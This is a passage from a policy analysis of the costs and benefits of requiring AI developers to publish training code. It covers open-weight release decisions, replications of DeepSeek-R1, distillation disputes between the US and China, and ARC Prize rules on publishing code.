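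Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched its model in October and sold access before releasing the weights on 4 November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still listed the model as proprietary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which ranked it fourth of 215 on the firm's Intelligence Index. Habibi's economic model includes this option of selling access for a period first.

Alibaba's flagship in the 2025 Transparency Index, Qwen 3, had open weights. In mid-November 2026 the company launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. Amazon's 2025 flagship, Nova Premier, was closed, but on 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which immediately became the leading American open-weight model.

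These cases fit Habibi's finding that developers with a larger lead are less likely to open a model, though Amazon shows that companies don't all move in the same direction. They also show how easily a company can change its mind about weights. Except in the case of OPT, however, the companies were deciding only whether and when to release weights, and none offered full training code.

### An open letter about weights

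The industry had a good opportunity to discuss training code in July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the open letter mentioned earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

The letter, which Microsoft hosts, does not ask developers to publish training code. The signatories want governments to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want lawmakers to protect ordinary distillation and use narrower measures against unlawful copying. The shared datasets and tools would be new public assets, and none of the signatories promised to contribute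 their own.

The signatories argue that open models let a broad community examine how AI behaves, find vulnerabilities and build safeguards, and they compare this with the history of open-source software. The same argument could apply to training code, because an auditor with the training code and data could examine considerably more than one with only the weights. The letter doesn't include this point, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. EleutherAI, which publishes everything, and OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, could both sign it.

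Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, Axios reported. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He instead supports controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, making a pandemic virus might take much less time than distributing a vaccine.

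Iaso (2026) argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban on open weights. The concern has some basis, because Amodei himself says that developers can hardly apply guardrails to open weights or withdraw them after release. Every highly capable open-weight model might therefore fail a safety test that required working guardrails, though some might pass one that measured only dangerous knowledge.

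Neither Amodei's statement nor the letter mentions publishing training code. The two sides argued about whether people should be free to download finished models, and neither proposed making companies reveal how they had built them. This omission suggests that a government proposing such a mandate could expect few allies among large developers, though it doesn't show how the companies would respond to one.

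### What the fully open developers release, and who pays

Organisations that do publish their pipelines have unusual sources of money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute, which makes Olmo. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million of support for the institute's work on open models, about half from each. Ettinger and colleagues released the files from every stage of Olmo 3's development, along with tools for tracing the model's output back to its training data.

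Ai2's newest release is much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released them with training code, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints to help researchers study training with modest computing power. Amazon published Ergo's weights the next day. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest Olmicro model, although it uses only a fraction of them for each token. The two releases had different aims, so Olmicro's lower capability should not be attributed to the publication of its code.

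Apertus is a public project that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on a public machine. Mozilla's report cites it as an example of developers releasing "all of it: weights, data, training code". For the first version, the team supplied scripts that rebuild the pretraining dataset from public sources, which is a practical way around the copyright problem. The newer Apertus 1.5 also includes the preference pairs and stage-by-stage checkpoints described earlier.

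Researchers at Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publish their code, data and weights. They also plan and record their experiments in public, so outsiders can see the failed attempts as well as the final recipe. Google supplied computing time on its own chips. For a commercial developer, a log of failures could be more sensitive than the final code, because it would save rivals from repeating expensive mistakes.

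Nvidia's Nemotron models are the main example of a large company publishing its training code. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia promised to publish the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the original training exactly, because they won't have any data that Nvidia can't redistribute. This is still far more than the other big technology companies release.

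None of these developers depends mainly on selling access to the model it publishes. Donors, taxpayers or chip buyers cover the cost. A rival that copies Olmo doesn't take away the Allen Institute's customers, and may even help the institute show its funders that the work was useful. C is therefore small for all of these developers, and in some cases negative. It could be enormous for a company such as Anthropic, which makes its money by selling access.

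### Comparing the results at similar cost

Fully open models have usually had much less computing power behind them than the leading closed models. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic needed for pretraining as

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. Using figures from the developers' own reports gives these estimates:

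| Model | What the developer published | N | D | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, largest | Full pipeline | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus, first version, largest | Full pipeline, with scripts to rebuild the data | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen 3, 32B version | Weights | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and some code | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

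Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 400 times the figure for Olmo 3. Developers of the strongest closed models no longer disclose enough for a simple calculation of training compute. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

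Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 are useful to compare because the two models are the same size. Olmo's reasoning version comes close to Qwen on many of the tests that the Olmo team ran on both, even though Alibaba trained Qwen on about six times as many tokens. Those results show no sign that publishing the pipeline made Olmo's training less effective. However, Olmo came out seven months later, so its developers could learn from work that others had published in the meantime.

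Stanford HAI goes further, reporting that Olmo 3.1 Think, an updated version with 32 billion parameters, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes this to pruning, deduplicating and carefully selecting data "alone", which is too strong because the Allen Institute also put Olmo through extensive reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a fully open model can do well at some tasks that were hard a year earlier. It doesn't show that Olmo is among the leading models of late 2026, since a model can match a much larger one on a few mathematics or coding tests while being worse at most other things.

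Computing power doesn't explain everything, though. By the same rule of thumb, Apertus took nearly twice as much to train as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a composite of tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Apertus came out nine months later, but its developers concede that fully open models trail open-weight ones.

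Several things other than publication could account for this. The Swiss team excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text collected before they opted out. It devoted around 40 percent of its tokens to languages other than English, which does little for scores on English tests. DeepSeek's engineers may also have had a better training recipe. A rule on publishing training code would not require a company to adopt the Swiss team's policies on data or languages, so Apertus's scores are weak evidence of how such a rule would affect capability.

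### How far open weights trail closed models

Open-weight developers as a group are much closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using the Progress Index, a scale Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight release, he calculated how long it had been since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

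Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind at release. Earlier flagships had lags in the same range: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model arrives. By 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the top closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

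Other estimates depend on the test used. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla fitted a trend to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from those with private questions.

| Source | Basis | Estimated lag |
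|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

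The longer lag on private tests is a reason not to take the public scores at face value. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not, and some benchmark questions end up in training data. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. When Mozilla tested how well models retrieve several facts from a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro got 41 percent. All these estimates also start from public releases, and Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

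Even so, a lag of a few months is surprisingly short given how much more the closed developers spend. Lambert expected the difference in computing power to produce a growing lead, but it didn't. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next round of training. Amodei says distillation is much of the reason Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of American ones.

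The lag shows roughly how much of a lead closed developers have when they keep both weights and code secret, and thus how much time they could lose. A lead of three or six months is far shorter than the 12 months in the invented example above, although even a short lead can be valuable when customers quickly switch to the best model. The lag also shows that a mandate limited to open-weight models would still affect some very capable developers, such as Moonshot and Amazon, whose work is worth copying.

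### From what developers prefer to what they would do

This evidence suggests that strong developers think C is greater than B. It does not show that they would refuse to publish their training code under a rule. Whether they would leave a market also depends on V, the earnings they would give up there, which cannot be inferred from voluntary releases.

Gentle pressure has had some effect. When the Transparency Index team asked companies to prepare reports in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, eight of 13 companies explained how they protect their weights from theft, and some disclosed this for the first time because of the index. But this information was easy to reveal. Only IBM responded to the same request with usable training code, and half as many companies prepared reports in the second year. The threat of an embarrassing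 score seems to be enough to make a company describe its security, but not enough to make it release its code. Since a low score carries no legal penalty, this is weak evidence about the effect of a fine or a ban on sales.

The evidence lacks a comparison between two companies with similar money, staff, computing power and business models, only one of which publishes its training code. Nvidia, IBM and the Allen Institute differ from the leading closed developers in too many other ways for comparisons with them to rule out the selection effect described earlier.

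The voluntary record is more informative about whether developers would respond to a rule by closing their models. Without any legal pressure, Meta launched a closed model after years of open ones, and Alibaba kept the weights of a flagship model private. OpenAI already releases some open models and keeps its better ones closed. Companies like these could avoid a rule that covered only open-weight releases by closing more of their models. The record doesn't show how developers would respond to a rule that covered closed models too, because no leading developer whose business depends on selling access has yet published its full pipeline.

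## How much a secret training pipeline is worth

A developer that publishes its training code loses only what rivals could not soon have learned some other way. This loss, C, is small if rivals would have worked out the same methods within weeks, and large if they would have needed years.

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test because DeepSeek published only part of what a rival would want. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a paper outlining the method. It withheld the training code, the data and many of the settings. Other teams began rebuilding these in public almost at once, and the dates and scores of their versions give a rough idea of what the secrets were worth.

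### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, started trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 within about a week of its release. The project's launch post, *Open-R1*, listed three gaps in what DeepSeek had published: how it collected its data, the training code and settings, and how results depended on the amount of data and computing power. In a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a contributor called the missing data-processing and training code the "secret sauce".

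Basic training code was the quick part. Hugging Face's *Open-R1: Update #1* reports that by 2 February anyone could run DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm with a public library called TRL, although doing so used a lot of memory. The team also spent the project's first week working out how to get R1 to write training examples efficiently, and settled on using 32 H100 chips. Those chips would cost about $11,000 a week at the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed.

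The data took longer. DeepSeek had made a set of smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. On 10 February Hugging Face released R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems and said that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting model at 36.7 percent on AIME 2024, a contest for American high-school students, compared with 55.5 percent for DeepSeek's model of the same size.

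By 26 May, 18 weeks after R1's release, Hugging Face had a better dataset of 350,000 checked solutions. Its project page, *Open R1*, reports close scores for Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek's. On AIME, Hugging Face's model got 52.7 and DeepSeek's got 51.3 in the same setup. Hugging Face's model was also slightly ahead on science and programming questions, but it got 89.0 to DeepSeek's 93.5 on a broader mathematics test.

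Other teams matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 72.6 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 72.7 and 73.0 for models trained on two rebuilt datasets, and 56.7 for a model trained on a dataset of only 1,000 examples. These comparisons slightly overstate the other teams' results, because most teams started from models that Alibaba had already post-trained, whereas DeepSeek started from base models. Also, only two projects reported properly removing test questions from their data.

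Nearly all of these datasets also consist of R1's answers. The teams recreated the small models by questioning R1, so they didn't need to learn how DeepSeek had trained it.

A team from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning itself. As they describe in *DAPO* (2025), they started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used in one of its own experiments, so differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison. The model attempts each question 16 times. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

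A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

This method was public, but it took the team only to 30 on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47. They then made a series of changes:

| Change, added in this order | AIME 2024 score |
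|---|---|
| Published method alone | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42 |
| Discard questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

The last change shows that a valuable secret can be small. It takes only a few lines of code, but somebody had to discover that it mattered. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The new program discards such questions and draws others until the batch is full.

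The team published its code and data on 17 March, eight weeks after R1 came out. On this one test, then, the details missing from DeepSeek's paper were worth about 17 points for those eight weeks. But ByteDance is very rich, and a weaker team might have needed much longer. ByteDance may also have found different tricks from DeepSeek's.

Once rebuilt, the material spread quickly. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), another public version of the same kind of training, took more than half of its 129,000 practice questions from Hugging Face's dataset. But many attempts failed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that outsiders had made by applying more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. It could not confirm the gains of 10 to 15 percent that one team had reported, and it found only one model that was robustly better than the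 original.

The main reinforcement learning projects that Zhang and colleagues compare all used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than R1. Hugging Face had planned to rebuild the reinforcement learning and then the whole sequence of stages, but its page marks only the distillation step as complete. As of April 2026, nobody had updated the code for about seven months, according to Ecosyste.ms. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's secrecy prevented a full replication, because better models had appeared by then and repeating R1's full training would have cost a lot of money to recreate a model that people could download for free.

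### Which parts are hard to rediscover

Infrastructure code spreads a training run across many chips and keeps them busy. It is difficult to write, but public substitutes exist. ByteDance's team used an open framework called verl, and DeepSeek had given away several of its own tools. The savings from better code are proportional to the computing bill. If a rival's code made training 20 percent cheaper, a company planning a $300 million run would save $60 million, while a university spending $10,000 would save $2,000. Publishing infrastructure code therefore mostly helps developers with large clusters, who are also best able to write their own.

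The R1 projects provide little evidence about the cost of rediscovering a pretraining data mixture, because nearly all of them began with weights that another company had already pretrained. A developer finds a good mixture by training many trial models on different mixtures. A rival that copies the mixture avoids paying for the trials but still has to pay for the full training run. Some companies clearly value this information. xAI, for example, has gone to court to argue that a California disclosure law would expose trade secrets about its data.

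A poorer rival would probably gain most from published post-training code, practice tasks and reward designs, because it could start from free weights and skip pretraining, the most expensive stage. TinyZero, one of the small projects Hugging Face lists, reproduced R1's basic reasoning behavior in a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30.

A training pipeline is easier to reproduce for mathematics, because a program can check the answers. ByteDance's team made checking simpler still by rewriting contest questions so that every answer was a whole number. For a long office task, someone has to build a simulated workplace and decide what counts as good work. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the public reasoning datasets concentrated on mathematics and coding. The quick reproductions of R1 therefore probably understate how long a rival would need to rebuild the practice tasks and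 rewards behind a current commercial model.

Developers also learn a lot from experiments that fail. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes published reinforcement learning research as full of conflicting methods, with little guidance on which to choose, and calls on companies to disclose more details. But the final training code contains the choices that worked and omits the ones that failed. A rule that covered only this code would let developers keep most of their negative results secret. Rivals could repeat the successful run but would have less help improving on it.

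### Papers, employees and theft

Ideas move between companies even when their code is secret. OpenAI researchers published a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO in 2017. DeepSeek published a simpler relative, GRPO, in 2024, and ByteDance's team modified GRPO a year later. DeepSeek and ByteDance could each build on a rival's work without seeing its production code.

Companies also arrive at the same ideas independently. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024 without revealing its training method. Hugging Face noted that DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later, and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had discovered some similar ideas.

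An engineer who leaves for a competitor also takes knowledge along. The engineer is not allowed to take files but will probably remember which experiments failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Knowledge spreads slowly and incompletely this way, since no single engineer knows the whole pipeline, but it can include the negative results that a code release would omit.

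Outright theft can transfer more at once. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The indictment concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters, which are most useful to an organisation with its own large cluster. Publishing such software would end the trade-secret protection on which the indictment relied.

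### The dispute over distillation

The biggest argument in 2026 has been about distillation, which doesn't require access to the training code. In April the White House accused China of a coordinated campaign to extract capabilities from American models. Its memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, described tens of thousands of proxy accounts that helped users avoid detection.

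Three US security agencies went further on 8 September, when they named six Chinese companies and alleged that distillation was the core of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. They also accused DeepSeek of using Grok 4 and versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to generate training data for R1 and another model. Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so at least that part of the accusation must concern later training.

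China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique and accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has made distillation part of an older complaint about stolen intellectual property, and predicts that export controls and sanctions will target models and algorithms more directly.

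The ministry called the accusations groundless, but it mostly defended distillation as normal and did not address the specific claims about each company. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) provides independent evidence that the practice is widespread. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Distillation is not itself illegal, although it can break a developer's terms of service. The American agencies acknowledge that companies also use it legitimately.

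How much it helps is less clear. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that capabilities built this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice.

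If the American agencies are right, keeping training code secret has done little to stop rivals from catching up. But these rivals would still depend on access to American models, and published training code could end that dependence.

### How fast methods spread

Estimates of how far one group of developers trails another usually compare finished models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones in May 2025 and said the lag was shrinking. That estimate is old for this industry, but it is close to more recent ones for open-weight models, such as Epoch AI's four months.

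Training methods may spread more slowly or more quickly than a four-month lag between models suggests. A rival may match a score by using more chips, distilling a better model or finding another method, yet still lack a technique that would cut its costs. Another rival may know how to train a better model but lack the computing power to do it.

*DAPO* is one of the few papers that let us see the effects of methods and computing power separately, because the base model stayed the same. The improved recipe overtook DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps. The saving in computing power was somewhat smaller, because the program has to generate extra answers to replace the questions it discards. A developer with plenty of spare chips could have made up for some of the missing recipe by training for longer.

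A hypothetical recipe that halved the cost of a whole training run would save $150 million on a $300 million run but only about $1.4 million on a run the size of Olmo 3's. A leading developer therefore has most reason to fear the rivals with the most computing power.

### What the bond market reveals

Financial markets might offer another estimate of what secrecy is worth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines US government bonds around 47 major model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It extends work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields fell around model releases, most of them closed.

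Each window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. Many of the windows overlap, so Björkegren estimates the effects of the two kinds of release together:

daily change in yield = usual trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + noise.

The total movement is the sum of the separate effects for each day of the window. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The difference of 27 to 30 basis points is statistically significant. When Björkegren pools all the releases, the movement is roughly zero.

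The contrast between open and closed releases holds in several checks, including shorter and longer windows, and no single release seems to drive it. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explains it. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and the interpretation assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

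However, the study has almost no bearing on training code. Björkegren sorts models only by whether people can download the weights. To inform a release rule, the study would need to compare otherwise similar open-weight models with and without published training code. Long-term bond yields also reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the economy, so they can't be used to measure the value of one company's recipe. Share prices would be more relevant, but Björkegren's results for technology companies are too noisy to support a conclusion.

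### Why a short lead can still be valuable

People draw opposite conclusions from this leakage. Supporters of a release rule can argue that developers would lose little by publishing, because rivals soon catch up anyway. Opponents can answer that a developer with only a few months' lead will want to keep all of it.

Let m be what a developer earns for each month it is ahead, L₀ its lead if it keeps the pipeline secret and L₁ its lead if it publishes. Ignoring other effects,

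C = m(L₀ − L₁).

In the earlier invented example, m was $50 million and publication cut the lead from 12 months to three, a loss of $450 million. If leaks already limit the lead to four months and publication cuts it to two, the loss is only $100 million. Supporters make this argument, and their arithmetic is correct.

But a four-month lead at $50 million a month brings in $200 million, less than the $300 million the recipe cost. A company earning that little would stop doing the research whether or not it had to publish. Companies that keep investing despite short leads must expect to earn more per month, or to keep their customers after the lead has gone. If m is $150 million, the developer makes a $300 million profit with a four-month lead and breaks even with a two-month one. So C can be high even when leads are short.

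If customers stay because they like the product, have built their software around it or get it with a cloud contract, the developer's earnings depend much less on L₀ and it can afford to publish. Earnings still depend heavily on L₀ at a company whose customers switch models every few weeks.

DeepSeek's choices suggest that secrecy is worth more for some parts of the pipeline than for others. It gave away engineering tools and the outline of its method but withheld the data and settings that would have saved ByteDance eight weeks. The supporters' argument is strongest for infrastructure and older methods, and weakest for new reward designs and practice tasks, which a rival with open weights and a modest cluster could use immediately.

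The timing of publication would therefore matter a lot. A rule requiring developers to publish training code on the day they release a model would expose the code when their lead was worth most. If developers could wait a year, rivals would usually have matched the model already, though the code might still show those rivals how to train such a model more cheaply.

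## Competitions and grants that require published code

Some AI contests pay only the teams that publish their code. A team can build its system, see how well it does and then decide whether the prize money is worth publishing its code. When a strong team refuses, its score is often still public, so anyone can work out how much performance the contest lost because of the rule.

The most useful record comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that has run yearly contests since 2024 on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorizing old ones doesn't help much. Teams submit programs to Kaggle, a data-science competition website, which runs them offline on puzzles the teams have never seen.

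### The team that turned down first prize

In 2024, 1,430 teams entered. The startup MindsAI got the highest score, 55.5 percent, but was ineligible because it did not publish its code (ARC Prize, 2024). The ARChitects published their code and won the $25,000 first prize with 53.5 percent.

If the cost of the rule is the gap between the best score and the best published one, it was two percentage points that year. The private test had 100 puzzles, so this amounts to about two puzzles. A score near 54 percent on 100 puzzles has a standard error of

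√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points, and a different set of puzzles might easily have put the ARChitects ahead. But the cost was low only because the runner-up was nearly as good and was willing to publish. The third-placed team scored 40 percent. If the ARChitects had also refused, the rule would have cost 15.5 points.

MindsAI stayed in the contest and got the publicity without publishing its code. In terms of the earlier condition for staying, V + B > C, its choice shows only that it expected to lose more by publishing than it would gain from $25,000 and some recognition. Any company that hopes to sell its work could easily expect such a loss.

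The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and they conceded that paying teams to open their code was "not quite compatible" with such companies. Some of those startups may never have entered. If so, the gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects understates what the competition lost because of the rule.

MindsAI kept its code secret, but its ideas still inspired rivals. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report, outlines the approach. MindsAI took a small language model, trained it on public and synthetic puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each test puzzle before asking for an answer. This last step, called test-time training, became the dominant method among the entries that used language models.

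### Publishing before the score is known

The organisers made the rule stricter the next year. For its second contest, ARC Prize (2025) required teams to publish their solutions before seeing their official scores. Teams also had to put everything they had written into the public domain or under a similarly permissive licence, so a competitor could build a product from it without paying or giving credit.

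The new order makes publishing code less attractive to a commercial team, because the team must decide before it knows whether it has won. If it thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning, it is giving up its code for an expected $10,000 (ignoring the smaller prizes), rather than the certain $25,000 it would be offered after winning. It also loses the secrecy of its code even if it comes sixth.

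Under the stricter rule, the number of teams rose slightly to 1,455, while the number of entries fell from 17,789 to 15,154. The organisers also introduced harder puzzles, doubled the computing power available to each entry and added $100,000 to the grand prize for reaching 85 percent, so the rule's effect can't be separated from the effects of those changes. A hobbyist also counts the same as a funded company in these totals, and the argument about release rules is mostly about companies.

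One company, the small Swiss firm Giotto.ai, was leading in an undated snapshot of the contest leaderboard published by ARC Prize, but it is missing from the final list that ARC Prize (2025) announced in December. The leaderboard used a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, which outside companies may have seen when the organisers tested commercial models. The final list used a different 120 that nobody outside had seen.

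| Team | Contest leaderboard (semi-private set) | Final list (private set) |
|---|---|---|
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | Not listed |
| NVARC | Not in the top five at the time | 24.03% |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |
| rxe | 10.42% | Not listed |
| Lonnie | Not in the top five at the time | 6.67% |

ARC Prize did not say whether Giotto.ai had refused to publish its code, as MindsAI had. In 2024 it added a note explaining why MindsAI was ineligible, but its 2025 announcement doesn't mention Giotto.ai.

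Giotto.ai probably never got an official score, because it chose not to publish its code, missed a deadline, withdrew or failed some other condition. Only a choice not to publish would count against a release rule. A bad result on the private puzzles could also explain the absence, as it may for rxe, but Giotto.ai would have had to score below 6.53 percent, a fall of more than three quarters. The largest fall among the teams with scores in both columns was Barbadillo's, at 45 percent.

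Giotto.ai has since described its system at length in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026), including the architecture, how the team generated 2.3 million synthetic puzzles and which parts of the training recipe raised the score. This makes it less likely that the company was determined to keep its methods secret, although a company can describe them and still withhold the program.

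If the rule did keep Giotto.ai off the list, it probably lowered the winning score in 2025 by somewhere between zero and three points. Giotto.ai scored 3.05 points more than NVARC, but on different puzzles. If Giotto.ai's score had fallen on the private set by the same proportion as the ARChitects' did, it would have been about 26.4 percent, 2.4 points above NVARC's. If it had fallen by the same proportion as MindsAI's, it would have been 22.2 percent, and NVARC would have won anyway.

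MindsAI published its code and a paper. It came third with 12.64 percent and received $5,000, a fifth of what it had turned down a year earlier. By then it was competing with Tufa Labs as a partner, an AI research company that may have had a different policy on openness. Its method was also probably less valuable to keep secret, since the ARChitects and others had published working versions of test-time training. If so, one team's decision to publish left the next team with less to lose by publishing. A rule that covered every developer might have the same effect, though contest entrants had much less to lose than a company with a commercial model.

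### What rivals did with the published code

The winning system from NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, shows both the benefit of publication and why developers worry about it. NVARC built on the ARChitects' published 2024 entry, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia says its researchers extended that work by using open-weight models to generate a large collection of new puzzles in advance, then training a 4-billion-parameter model small enough to run within Kaggle's limits.

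The ARChitects came second with 16.53 percent, behind the 24.03 percent scored by NVARC, the Nvidia team that had started from their work. Without NVARC they would have won $25,000 instead of $10,000, so counting only prize money, they lost $15,000 to a much richer company. For everyone else, the best published score was 7.5 points higher than it would have been without NVARC. Not all of that gain can be credited to publication, because Nvidia's team might have done well with a system of its own.

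The ARChitects didn't retreat into secrecy. They had replaced their 2024 method with a different kind of language model, and they published that too.

Giotto.ai also borrowed from the ARChitects' 2024 solution. Its program generates around 180 possible answers to each puzzle and checks how plausible each one looks when the puzzle is rotated or reflected, because a correct answer should look right in every orientation. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues say that the ARChitects' solution largely inspired this scoring method. If Giotto.ai did refuse to publish its own code, it rejected a rule that it had benefited from.

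The Giotto.ai team's account of its progress gives some idea of what a rival saves by starting from code that works:

| Change, in this order | Contest leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| First attempt, with a small Llama model | 3.75% |
| Better settings | 5.00% |
| Different architecture | 7.08% |
| Run on all the puzzles instead of half of them | 12.08% |
| Much longer training, to push the model past memorisation | 19.86% |
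| A second way of reading each grid | 25.00% |
| Training on several kinds of task at once | 27.08% |

The fourth row reflects an embarrassing mistake. The team discovered by luck that it had been processing only half the hidden puzzles, then had to make the program fast enough to get through the rest in time. Readers can learn the idea of longer training from a paper, but fast code that handles every puzzle is harder to get that way, and anyone who downloads a working program already has it.

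Smaller teams benefited as well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a puzzle solver with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent by itself on the public puzzles. They then combined it with NVARC's published solution and reached 31.53 percent on the 2026 contest leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's official score. The two scores are again from different puzzles, so the true gain may be smaller.

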